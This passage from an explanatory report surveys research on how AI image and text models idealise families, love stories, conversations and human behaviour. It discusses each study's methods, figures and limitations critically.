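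About 14% of the prompts were about family life, none of them from South Africa, and Nayak and colleagues don't give separate scores for these prompts. "Family" and "wedding" were among the words that raters most often marked as badly drawn, perhaps partly because the words are common in the prompts. As in earlier studies of this kind, the raters agreed only weakly (0.32 out of 1) about how well pictures fitted their prompts.

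Refusals can also distort how generated pictures show families. Google's Imagen 3 blocked 290 of the 983 prompts, mainly because of rules against depicting children, while GPT-Image blocked five. Strict rules of this kind make a service show fewer children than its model would otherwise draw, whatever the training data contained.

### Houses, cars and warm light

Image generators make people look richer or poorer depending on where the prompt says they come from. When Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for an American man with his car, the car was shiny and new, but for Iraqi and Ethiopian men it was broken-down. DALL-E likewise gave an African man a more modest, run-down house than it gave an American man. When the prompt named no country, Stable Diffusion's household scenes were mostly North American in style, including 96% of its kitchens and all of its backyards.

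Meyer describes a similar default in DALL-E's pictures, which he says tend to look like "a strange kind of 1950s middle-class suburbia". This is an expert's impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that rewriting a prompt can make a family more diverse without changing its apparent income or mood. One of his DALL-E 3 pictures, printed by Science News Explores, shows people looking almost creepily happy around a family dinner table.

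None of the family studies above counted smiles, so the evidence is much stronger on who appears in family pictures than on how happy the people look. The better-known complaint, however, is about smiling families.

Rewriting prompts to correct cultural errors could also make the pictures more flattering. Nayak and colleagues took the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country and had a language model add details such as the relatives' ages, their clothes and the food on the table. An automatic score for how well Flux's pictures fitted the prompts rose from 7.3 to 8.4. The instructions to the language model also asked for a mood and a photographic style, and gave "cinematic, warm lighting" as an example.

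It is also uncertain how much more accurate the pictures became. The automatic score correlated only weakly with human ratings (.31, compared with .42 between two human raters). The researchers chose prompts that had produced poor results the first time, so some prompts might have scored better on a second attempt without added detail.

### Bedtime stories for sons and daughters

Parents who ask a chatbot for a bedtime story often mention whether it is for a son or a daughter. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) tested how this detail changes the story. Their prompt gave the storyteller's role, the child's gender and the family's country of origin, and asked for a story of 100 to 200 words. They generated five stories for each combination of these details with each of 16 models, covering 35 countries and 12 storyteller roles, from mothers to family doctors.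 After removing refusals and faulty outputs, they had 62,873 stories.

They then counted words from published lists for agency (initiative and getting things done) and communion (kindness and care for others). The first two columns give matches per 1,000 words, and the last column adjusts for differences between models, storytellers and countries.

| Kind of word | For daughters | For sons | Difference for sons |
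|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| Sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| Ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| Assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | −3.7% |

The differences are smaller on the page than the percentages suggest. In a 150-word story, a son would get about 0.4 more agency words and 0.5 fewer communion words than a daughter. No parent could notice this in one story, but over years of nightly stories the difference would add up to a few hundred words.

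Career words were more than twice as common in stories for sons, but the list had only eight such words, and they appeared just 320 times in the whole collection. The stories for sons also had 19% more words for bad conduct. This might mean more villains or more mischief, which would make the stories slightly darker as well as more assertive, but word counts alone can't show which character does what.

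The general pattern held for all 35 countries and all 12 storytellers, but it varied more between models. Overall, the ratio of agency words to communion words was 16% higher for sons. It was about 2.5% higher for Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024, a difference that could be due to chance. It was about 49% higher for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the most recent models in the study. The storyteller's gender made little difference to agency or communion, but the gap in sociable words was wider when the storyteller was a man.

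To check whether the word counts reflect what happens in the stories, three readers compared 50 pairs, and they agreed well with one another. Their judgements of warmth and care correlated fairly strongly with the communion counts (.67), but their judgements of initiative correlated only weakly with the agency counts (.25), and their judgements of ability almost not at all (.04). The claim that daughters get warmer stories is therefore better supported than the claim that sons get stories about bolder or cleverer characters. For this reason, Muthukumarana and colleagues treat their main results as differences in language rather than in what the characters do.

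The study varied the listener's gender, not the hero's. Models may often make the hero a boy when the story is for a son, and part of the difference would then come from how they write about boys and girls in general. The study also had no human-written stories for comparison, so it can't show whether parents who make up their own bedtime stories treat sons and daughters more alike than the models do.

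## Love, conflict and endings in generated stories

Several studies of love and conflict in generated fiction compare it with human texts, unlike the study of bedtime stories. Researchers who report that a model idealises love have usually measured who loves whom, how much conflict the characters go through, how the story ends, or how much a set of stories varies.

Stories can be realistic by one of these measures and unrealistic by another. A hundred love stories might have realistic casting and plenty of quarrels and still all end in a wedding. Researchers can compare the couples with census figures, but for conflict and endings they mostly have to compare the model's stories with other stories.

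### Characters as a network

In *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, Nonaka and Perry (2025) measured conflict in stories without having anyone read them. They had four models write roughly 250 science-fiction stories each, and took 255 human-written ones from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright books.

A program turned each story into a signed network of its characters. It cut the story into units of about 1% of its sentences, looked for characters' names in each unit, and linked any two characters who appeared in the same unit. A sentiment classifier scored every unit. If the average score of the units two characters shared was positive, their link counted as +1, and otherwise as −1.

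In an invented story, Anna has a husband, Ben, and a sister, Cara. Anna and Ben share three units, which the classifier scores at +2, +1 and −1. The average is about +0.7, so their link is +1 even though one unit is negative. Anna and Cara share two units, scored at −2 and +0.5, so their link is −1. Ben and Cara never meet. The network has two of its three possible links, a density of 0.67, and the average link is 0. Adding a cheerful lunch for Ben and Cara would raise the density to 1 and the average link to 0.33.

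The second column below gives the share of links that are positive, which is (1 + *w*)/2 when the average link is *w*. The last two columns show clustering, which Nonaka and Perry calculated separately for positive and negative links. Clustering is high when the characters linked to any one person are also linked to each other.

| Writer | Average link | Positive links | Density | Clustering, positive | Clustering, negative |
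|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | −0.06 | 47% | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.31 | 66% | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.37 | 69% | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 83% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.07 |

In the models' stories, most links between characters are positive and cluster closely, while the negative links hardly cluster. A band of friends facing a single villain would produce this pattern, because each friend has a negative link to the villain but only positive links to the others. In the human stories, the negative links cluster more than the positive ones, so whole groups of characters keep meeting in tense scenes. The human stories also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.40 in their average link, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for the models.

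The sign of a link reflects the mood of a passage, not how two characters feel about each other, so lovers who meet only at funerals would get −1. The density figures are even less reliable, because the program detects only names, and Nonaka and Perry noticed that models often repeat a name where a person would write "he". For this reason, they don't base their main conclusion on overall density.

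The choice of human stories matters more. Most are probably many decades old, and science fiction of that period has plenty of wars and monsters. The models also had to follow a fixed plan of ten chapters and 19 characters. It is fairly safe to conclude that the models' characters meet in more pleasant scenes than those of older science fiction, but this doesn't show that they love each other more. In the continuations that Li and colleagues studied, the final model's stories had less anger than human ones but also slightly less warmth.

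### The festival that saves the town

GPT-4o mini, a small model, left love out of its stories almost entirely when the prompt didn't ask for it. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) used the model to generate 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries, with prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story".

In the usual American story, a woman comes back to her small home town after stressful years in the city. She learns that young people are leaving, or that a developer wants to pull down the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she decides to stay. In the Norwegian version, she meets a forest spirit who warns her that people and nature are out of balance, and in a Ghanaian one, she teaches the village its traditional dances. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles beginning with "The Last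 Train", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian stories are called "The Whispering Pines".

Rettberg and Wigers conclude that these plots favour stability over change, because the heroine solves the problem by restoring what the town used to have. They contrast this with the best-known Norwegian folk tales, in which the hero, Askeladden, leaves home, wins a princess and half the kingdom by cunning, and never thinks of going back.

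The model also softened serious conflicts. In one of its Palestinian stories, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers hold rallies and paint murals, and eventually a peace agreement lets them go home. But another story ends with soldiers returning with raised rifles during a festival, and the heroine expects the struggle to continue.

Rettberg and Wigers had no human-written stories for comparison, and *Open Research Europe* published their study before peer review. They based their account of the plots on a close reading of the stories for four countries and a sample of others. They ask whether the prompt caused the similarity. It may well have contributed, since asking for "a Norwegian story" invites folklore and heritage in a way that asking for a story set in Oslo would not.

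They suggest that language models favour stability because they learn associations rather than causes. That explanation seems too general. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) compared characters in human-written and generated stories and found that the generated characters were *more* likely to change. Both findings could hold if the heroine changes while the town stays the same, or if the pattern belongs mainly to this model and prompt. But a model that had learned nothing about change would be unlikely to produce the *CASPER* result.

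### Falling in love with an artificial human

*Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) used story prompts in which someone creates an artificial human, and then either the creator or another person falls in love with it. The prompts did not specify any character's gender. Beguš had 250 American crowdworkers continue the stories in June 2019, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote 40 stories from the same prompts in March 2023.

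Ten of GPT-4's 40 stories (25%) had a same-sex couple, compared with 7.3% of the human stories and none of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 also made the creator a woman in 21 stories (52.5%), while the crowdworkers did so in about 10% of theirs. The literary tradition behind the prompt, which goes back to Ovid's tale of the sculptor Pygmalion, nearly always pairs a male creator with a female creation.

With only 40 stories, GPT-4's true rate of same-sex couples could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 40%. This range is calculated as if the stories were independent, so it may be too narrow. Beguš generated half of the stories one after another in the same browser window, and one about a three-way relationship appears to continue the previous one. Nine of the ten same-sex couples were pairs of women. Vonderhaar and colleagues found a similar shortage of male couples in generated pictures, so "inclusive"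 may be too broad a word for either result.

Beguš told Jason Pohl of UC Berkeley that developers' choices during value alignment, the part of post-training that concerns a model's values, can override what the model learned from its training data. That is plausible, since little in the literary tradition would lead a model to write about two women, but it remains a guess without a comparison between GPT-4 and its base model. GPT-3.5 wrote no same-sex couples, but it often left its characters without a gender, as the prompt had done, so this doesn't show a preference for heterosexual couples.

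The descriptions were more conventional. Across both models, the stories called male and female artificial humans intelligent 21 times each, but mentioned the beauty of female ones 19 times and of male ones three times. The stories had more female artificial humans, but not nearly enough to explain this difference.

The endings differed more than the casting. The GPT stories nearly always portrayed the relationship favourably and ended with a lesson such as "love knows no boundaries". In one of GPT-4's more eventful plots, an inventor named Dr. Elara Morgan (a name that also appears in the lighthouse stories) falls in love with her creation, Aria. A blackmailer threatens them, and they defeat his organisation together. The couple never quarrel, and all their trouble comes from outside the relationship.

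Only the human writers dealt with loneliness (25 stories), grief (11 stories), obsession or violence. In one story, a man has a copy of the woman he lost in a fire. He buys it the clothes she used to wear, and knows that it isn't her. In another, a man and a woman have each built a perfect partner, and the two partners meet while shopping and leave their makers for each other. Some of the crowdworkers' stories were incoherent, and Beguš rates the weaker ones as no better than GPT's, so the human writers' advantage was more in range than in skill.

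She repeated the test in May 2024 with 50 stories from Meta's Llama 3 and found them almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's. GPT-4 had improved a little by then, writing more dialogue and sometimes using a real place, such as San Francisco, but most of its earlier habits remained.

### Recognising couples and writing about them

Tests of how models *read* romance have found a bias against same-sex couples. In *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024) gave three small models conversations from film scripts and asked them to choose the speakers' relationship from a list of 13 types. They used only conversations between a man and a woman, and changed the characters' names without altering the rest of the dialogue.

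The smaller of two Llama 2 models recognised 69% of the romantic conversations as romantic when the names were replaced by X and Y. It recognised fewer when the names were two women's than when they were a man's and a woman's, and fewest when they were two men's. The other models showed a similar trend, although they recognised only 30% and 20% of the romantic conversations without names.

The gap was smaller for Asian names, apparently because Llama 2's internal representations barely distinguished men's names from women's in that group. A classifier predicting a name's gender from those representations was right 53% of the time for Asian names, no better than always guessing the more common gender, but 96% of the time for Black names and nearly 100% for white names. This difference helps show that the gap came from the model's assumptions about gender in couples.

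A model might pick up such an assumption from film scripts themselves. Suppose that half of all film conversations between a man and a woman are romantic, but only 2% of those between two men are, and that a certain exchange is four times as likely between lovers as between other people. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the exchange is romantic is 80% if the speakers are a man and a woman, and about 8% if they are two men. A model that always guessed "friends" for two men would usually be right, but it would miss every male couple who talked this way.

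These rates don't apply to Beguš's prompt, which already states that someone has fallen in love. The model only has to choose the genders, and post-training may influence that choice. Sancheti and colleagues also tested different models, which were small and dated from 2023. Their test set had no romantic conversations between two men or two women, so it can't show how the models would treat dialogue written for such a couple.

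Generated love stories can include same-sex couples and still have narrow plots. In *Safe but scripted*, Lai (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 ten prompts about everyday romance. Each prompt had three versions, for two men, two women, and a man and a woman, giving 120 texts in total. Lai first looked for overt bias, such as texts that presented a couple as less than a couple, and found none.

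The plots, however, differed by type of couple. Two women typically gave each other emotional support, which Lai calls the "Emotional Haven" script. Two men planned a future together ("Future Builders"), and a man and a woman followed a traditional pattern ("Default Template"). Each story is inoffensive on its own, and the problem appears only across the set, where stories about two women seldom involve buying a house.

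Lai studied 40 texts for each kind of couple, and other readers might group them differently. But Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025), in *Unequal Voices*, found a related pattern by another method. When they asked a small Llama model to speak as a queer man, it dwelt on how diverse and inclusive his workplace was, which it did not do when speaking as an ordinary man. Across their tests, LGBTQ+ characters in neutral settings repeatedly brought up identity.

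These results are compatible. A model could cast two women as lovers, give them the same plot as every other pair of women, and still mistake a conversation between two men in love for one between friends. Nobody has shown that any one model does all three, because the studies of casting, plots and film dialogue used different models.

### "At the altar, the nurse and"

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, measured a model's assumptions at several points in a story by fixing the first words and letting the model finish. This helps show where the assumptions take effect, which counting couples in finished stories doesn't. The prompt asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for a brief, realistic love story about a nurse. Some stories had to begin "At the altar, the nurse and", and others had to begin with the same words followed by "his partner", "her partner" or "their partner".

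For each opening, Rios-Sialer collected 201 stories and had three other language models judge whether the nurse was a man or a woman, and whether the couple was a man and a woman or of the same sex. Each answer becomes a score α between 0 and 1. The model's default after an opening *x* is the average score over all the stories *y* that might follow, each weighted by its probability:

default(*x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*) α(*y*)

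The estimate is a plain average over the sampled stories. The rows don't add up to 200% because some stories left the nurse's gender or the kind of couple unclear.

| Fixed opening | Male nurse | Female nurse | Man and woman | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 73% | 99% | 0% |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 2% | 92% | 95% | 3% |
| … "her partner" | 1% | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| … "their partner" | 4% | 79% | 90% | 1% |
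| … "his partner" | 87% | 12% | 68% | 20% |

Adding "her" changes the stories little, because the model was already writing about a woman, almost always named Sarah, but adding "his" changes nearly everything about them. Even the share of same-sex couples changes, though "his" doesn't specify the partner's gender. Rios-Sialer concludes that the model associates male nurses with gay relationships. The word "partner" can't fully explain this, since it had no such effect after "her".

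In about one in eight stories, the nurse was a woman even though the required words "his partner" implied a man. One of these stories begins with the nurse and his partner saying their vows, then mentions "her 6 AM shift", and turns out to be about Marcus, who has fallen in love with a nurse called Sarah, so the model kept the required words but changed who they referred to.

Rios-Sialer also defines a "deviance" for single stories: take the differences between a story's four scores and the four defaults, square them, average the squares and take the square root. A story about two men, one of them a nurse, has the scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. Its deviance is about 0.95 after "At the altar, the nurse and" but 0.53 after "his partner". The same story is less unusual once the opening has made room for it, so any measurement of a default has to state the point in the story at which it applies. (The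 average deviances in the paper, such as 0.62 after "his partner", are larger than this definition allows and seem to leave out the averaging step. Correcting this would halve them all and keep their order.)

Most nurses are women, so a default female nurse is partly accurate, but men make up far more than 2% of the profession. A low real-world share also doesn't explain the absence of same-sex couples when the opening was free, since even a 2% share would have produced about four in 201 stories. Beguš's experiment, where the figure was 25%, used a different model, GPT-4, and a prompt that was already about an unconventional relationship. A request for something "realistic" about a nurse may lead to more conventional assumptions.

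### Human romance is idealised too

A reader of romance novels might find this unsurprising. Romance publishers promise a happy ending, which is partly why people buy the books. If a model has learned from such books, its contented couples are an accurate picture of the genre, and any fault lies with human taste.

The objection is partly right about plots. The American story that Rettberg and Wigers describe is that of a Hallmark film, a type of American television romance made to a well-known formula, but without the romance. They cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark films, in which the heroine returned to the town where she grew up in 40% of them. "Most" of the model's 50 American stories followed the formula, so its plots may be more uniform than Hallmark's. The comparison is rough because the two counts used different definitions and the prompt pushed the model towards the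 nation's traditions.

Human texts written for the same task make a better comparison, and the stories by Beguš's crowdworkers come closest. The crowdworkers were amateurs, some of them also ended with "happily ever after", and they were more conventional than GPT-4 about who loves whom. Still, they wrote about failure, grief and deceit from the same two openings that led GPT to praise love in general. The subject may have made the difference larger than usual, because many of the films they had in mind, such as *Her* and *Ex Machina*, are warnings. An opening about two colleagues might have produced happier human stories.

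*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) matched the stories by subject instead. The researchers took ten winners of a flash-fiction competition, had GPT-4o reduce each to its premise, and then had it write a new story of the same length from the premise alone. Human raters, who didn't know which stories were the model's, found those stories kitschier even when they liked them better. Preference training could therefore reward kitsch. But ten pairs is a small sample, and competition winners are a much higher standard than the average paperback.

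*CASPER in the Machine* found that most human-written stories left something about a character open at the end, while models more often gave characters a definite conclusion. A definite conclusion can be sad, so this is evidence of tidy endings more than happy ones. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a writing tool developed with authors, cites earlier research in which professional writers found models' endings moralistic and predictable.

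The objection is weakest on variety. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people had written for prompts on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. Human judges and three automatic methods all found the models' stories more alike than the human ones. Raising the temperature or telling the models what to avoid did little to increase variety. The most advanced models converged on a generic plot that resembled individual human stories fairly well, so a single generated romance may be no more idealised than one a person might write.

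None of these comparisons used published romance novels, which are the subject of the objection. To test it, someone would have to give models the premises of a few hundred romances and compare the quarrels, separations and endings they write with those in the books. Without that test, it remains possible that models idealise love about as much as the genre does and differ mainly in applying its conventions to every request.

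How much this affects readers depends on what they ask for, and few ask only for "a love story". In *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), about half of users' requests for fiction were for fan fiction and more than a quarter were sexually explicit, and both figures are probably too low. Someone who asks for Harry Potter and Draco Malfoy as enemies who become lovers has already chosen the characters, much of the conflict and probably the ending. Further training can also change how a model writes. *Fabula* describes an experiment in which models trained on particular authors' works imitated their styles in short prose well enough to convince expert judges who didn't know its origin.

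## How models expect people to behave and fare

Companies sell simulated customers for testing products, and some social scientists use language models in place of survey participants or to predict how a crowd would react in a crisis. Unlike generated fan fiction, whose readers know the characters are invented, these outputs amount to claims about real people, such as that they would turn down a certain bet or keep up an exercise routine. Researchers can compare these claims with what people do, although some of the work on models' optimism lacked the data to do so.

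### Polite chatrooms

In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had language models talk to each other in simulated chatrooms. Each participant, or agent, had a social role. The model invented some roles, and others came from PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between crowdworkers who played characters based on short descriptions. The agents took turns in a fixed order, and each wrote two or three sentences on the assigned topic or stayed silent. The researchers ran 4,000 conversations using eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, 50 topics and groups of two to eight agents. They ran another 400 with a small Llama model and up to 32 agents.

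They first compared the jobs in the invented roles with estimates of the world's workforce in 2023 and with how often Google's digitised books mention examples of each kind of job.

| Kind of job | World workforce | Roles invented by the models | Mentions in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6 to 62.2% | 52.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | up to 13.5% | 13.6% |
| Farm work and unskilled labour | 40.2% | 0.7 to 6.4% | 1.7% |

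Relative to their numbers, the books mention professionals about 120 times as often as farm workers and labourers. This is a large reporting bias, and the roles the models invented lean the same way. Comparing those roles with the world's workforce may overstate the skew, though. One was a marketing coordinator in a suburb, and if the roles reflect a rich country, where few people farm, the gap would be smaller against that country's workforce.

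Bian and colleagues then compared the models' conversations with PersonaChat and with TopicalChat, in which pairs of crowdworkers discussed articles and facts they had just read. To measure whether early subjects dominated, the researchers used a program to pick out the keywords in each turn and give each a weight. They averaged each keyword's weight over the whole conversation, counting zero for turns where it was absent, so keywords that appeared in more turns tended to have higher averages. Keywords from the first seven turns had higher averages in the models' conversations than in people's, which the researchers call a primacy effect.

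The instructions might explain much of this. The agents had one assigned topic, while the PersonaChat workers had to bring in their characters' traits, which gave them a reason to change the subject. Thirty of the 50 topics were debate questions, and these produced the most repetitive conversations.

The models' conversations also had a more positive tone than people's, except that OpenAI's o3 was no more positive than the TopicalChat workers. In the small Llama model's chatrooms, the tone became more positive as groups grew beyond five. Some of the difference between models and people may come from the length of the turns, because the scoring program adds up the scores of all the words in a turn, and two or three mildly pleasant sentences usually score higher than one.

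The evidence on disagreement is better because it compares shares of words, which length doesn't affect. Words of disagreement and negation made up a smaller share of the models' text than of people's, even though the models discussed debate questions, which should produce more disagreement than the people's small talk with strangers, which they were paid to make. People also used more emotional words overall, so the models' conversations were more agreeable without being more emotional. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models were more inclined to cooperate than people, and more like one another.

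### Adding up success and failure

Pleasant conversation need not mean that a model expects people's lives to go well. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested models' expectations with 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, health habits and similar matters. In one, someone has exercised at home three times a week for two weeks, but has an unpredictable schedule. The researchers asked each model for the probability that the person would still be exercising later, and separately for the probability that the person would not. They scored the two answers, in percentage points, as

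Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

and called a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Of 16 models, 14 had positive scores, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. Only two of Anthropic's larger models had negative scores, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7).

These labels are misleading. The formula equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so overestimating failure raises the score as much as overestimating success. If 60% of people in some situation succeed, a model that answers 80% for success and 20% for failure is too optimistic, but its Skew is 0. The paper's abstract gives the example of a model that rates a startup's chance of success at 70% and of failure at 15%, which would count as pessimistic under the formula.

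Averaging a model's direct estimate of success with the estimate implied by its answer about failure, (P(success) + 100 − P(failure))/2, gives a fairer measure of how it expects things to turn out. Cho and Koshiyama report the two answers separately for six models, so the average can be calculated for each.

| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Combined estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
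| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

Haiku and Sonnet have opposite labels but nearly the same combined estimate, and Gemini Pro is labelled optimistic but has the lowest combined estimate of the six models. Nobody can say whether 46% or 51% is too high, because the scenarios are invented and have no outcomes. The benchmark does show that most models give too much probability to whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama attribute GPT-5.4-mini's score to this joint inflation, but they still count the model as optimistic.

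The same problem weakens the benchmark's evidence of pessimism. Sonnet gave low estimates of success, as a pessimist would, but its estimates of failure were also slightly low.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 base models with their post-trained versions, and found that the direction of the change in Skew differed between families. Post-training lowered the Skew of all five Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and raised that of all four Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. The Skew of Google's small Gemma 2 rose by 54 points. That of a Mistral model fell by 3, but only about 11% of its base version's answers were usable. Two of the Llama base models also gave usable answers only about 60% of the time. Skew doesn't measure whether post-training made people's prospects look better, but the researchers have released the models' responses, so others could recalculate the comparison with a measure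 that does.

Several checks suggest that the prompt's wording isn't the main cause of the score. Making the instructions more or less detailed didn't change the score's sign. Writing about "you" or a friend instead of "a person" moved it by less than two points in the models tested, so flattery of the user seems an unlikely cause. When a scenario stated the success rate, the models repeated it. But adding one sentence with an encouraging rather than a discouraging detail changed estimates by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Sonnet.

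In a pilot, Cho and Koshiyama also asked seven models to rate how significant the opportunities and risks in a scenario were and, in a second task, how strongly they would recommend acting or not acting. All seven models had positive scores on the first task, and six had negative scores on the second. The formula means even less here, because there is no reason for the two answers to add up to 100. Anyone who rated both the opportunities and the risks of a new business at 80 would get a score of +60.

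### Gains that feel bigger than losses

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 in a game with even odds would feel, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). In the main condition, each sum came in a separate prompt, so the model could not compare it with others.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 at about +50 and equal losses at only about −25. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

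strength of feeling = β × amount^ρ

with separate values for gains and losses. Here β is the strength of feeling about £1, and ρ is how quickly it grows with the amount. Eight of the nine post-trained models had a larger β for gains. In an earlier study with the same kind of task, people had rated gains and losses about equally. If people are the standard, the models' errors therefore run towards the pleasant, because bad outcomes feel too mild relative to good ones.

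The models also hardly distinguished between amounts of money. Their values of ρ lay between 0.01 and 0.37. At a ρ of 0.2, winning £12 feels only 1.6 times as good as winning £1, whereas at 0.88, the usual estimate from people's choices, it would feel about nine times as good.

Both patterns depended on the prompt. When Marks and Vollberg gave two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, all the sums in one list, the ratings rose almost in proportion to the amounts. GPT-5 nano no longer rated gains more strongly than losses, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly, which is a small pessimistic error if people rate them equally. When the researchers replaced the game with rising and falling share prices, both models again rated gains more strongly, but only when given each price change separately.

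These results come from asking models how *they* would feel. Marks and Vollberg chose this wording to match the human studies, and they note that a model might answer differently about a user's feelings. When they had models choose between gambles, the tilt towards gains largely disappeared. The models weighted losses 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily as equal gains, while the usual estimates for people are about 2. Someone with a weight of 2 would refuse a coin toss that wins £15 or loses £10, but a model with a weight of 1.1 would accept it and gain £2.50 on average.

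### People who calculate

Models may also expect people to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $100 has an expected value of $50, but many people would rather have $40 for certain. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave five models 9,831 problems of this kind and had them predict a participant's choice, either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The researchers already knew how often real participants had chosen each gamble.

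| | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | .48 | |
| GPT-4-Turbo, immediate answer | .41 | .60 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, step by step | .93 | .64 |
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | .28 | .48 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | .94 | .61 |

When the models reasoned before answering, they predicted that nearly everyone would take the gamble with the higher expected value. When they answered immediately, their predictions were less rational but not much closer to people's actual choices. GPT-4-Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities in some problems.

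A good forecaster might also look too rational on this test, but this explains little of the result. If 60% of people take the better gamble in every problem, the best guess about any one person is always the better gamble. When Liu and colleagues instead asked for the proportion of people who would choose each gamble, the correlation with expected value fell only slightly. They also had GPT-4o predict the choices of monkeys, and these predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

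People also overestimate each other's rationality. In a second experiment, models had to infer which objects someone liked from that person's choice among sets of objects. With reasoning, GPT-4o's inferences correlated at .97 with those people drew from the same 47 choices, and both fitted a model of a rational chooser. A chatbot that overestimates people's rationality may therefore seem sensible to its users. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may learn to assume rationality from edited writing, which contains fewer mistakes than people make, but they didn't test this.

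The models in this study date from 2024. A later test by the economist Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues used a guessing game. *Strategizing with AI* (2025), an early version of their study, says the game shows how many steps of reasoning a player takes. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, often two thirds, wins. With two thirds, if the others pick at random, their average is about 50 and the best choice is about 33. If the others all reason this far and pick 33, the best choice is 22. After *k* steps, the best choice is 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which approaches 0 as *k* grows.

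The published version tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. The models expected their opponents to reason through more steps than people do, and often lost because they chose numbers that were too low. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that this happened whether the opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists. Game theory textbooks give 0 as the answer for perfectly rational players, so the models may partly have been repeating the textbooks, although many textbooks also mention that real players choose higher numbers.

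Newer models become more rational in some respects but not others. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several model families with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed for people. Larger and more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people did, but often gave the rational answer to questions about beliefs. These were the models' own answers, and a model that chooses like a person may still predict people poorly.

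Models can also make choices similar to people's through a different process. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found that 12 models, like people, chose the expensive version of a product more often when the prompt made the purchase sound pleasurable rather than practical. According to the theory they were testing, people do this because they start to care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt that they could analyse showed both changes. A model that matches people's choices at one set of prices might therefore fail to match them at another.

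### Speaking for a group

In many simulations, researchers tell the model to answer as a member of a certain group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared such answers from four 2023 models, including GPT-4, with those of 3,200 Americans. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, some participants were members of the group answering for themselves, and others imitated a member.

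When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it said it couldn't fully see the images of crowds at the border. A person who can't see well has no particular reason to mention this. To check whether such answers were typical, Wang and colleagues tested whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members or to those of outsiders imitating them. For each question, they compared answers from four models using six measures of similarity.

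When asked what it is like to have a certain identity in America, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The comparisons aren't independent, since the six measures use the same answers. On two questions about views, one of them about immigration, the effect persisted for people with impaired vision and non-binary people but mostly disappeared for white people. It didn't appear when the task was to judge whether messages were offensive, but identity made little difference to the answers on that task.

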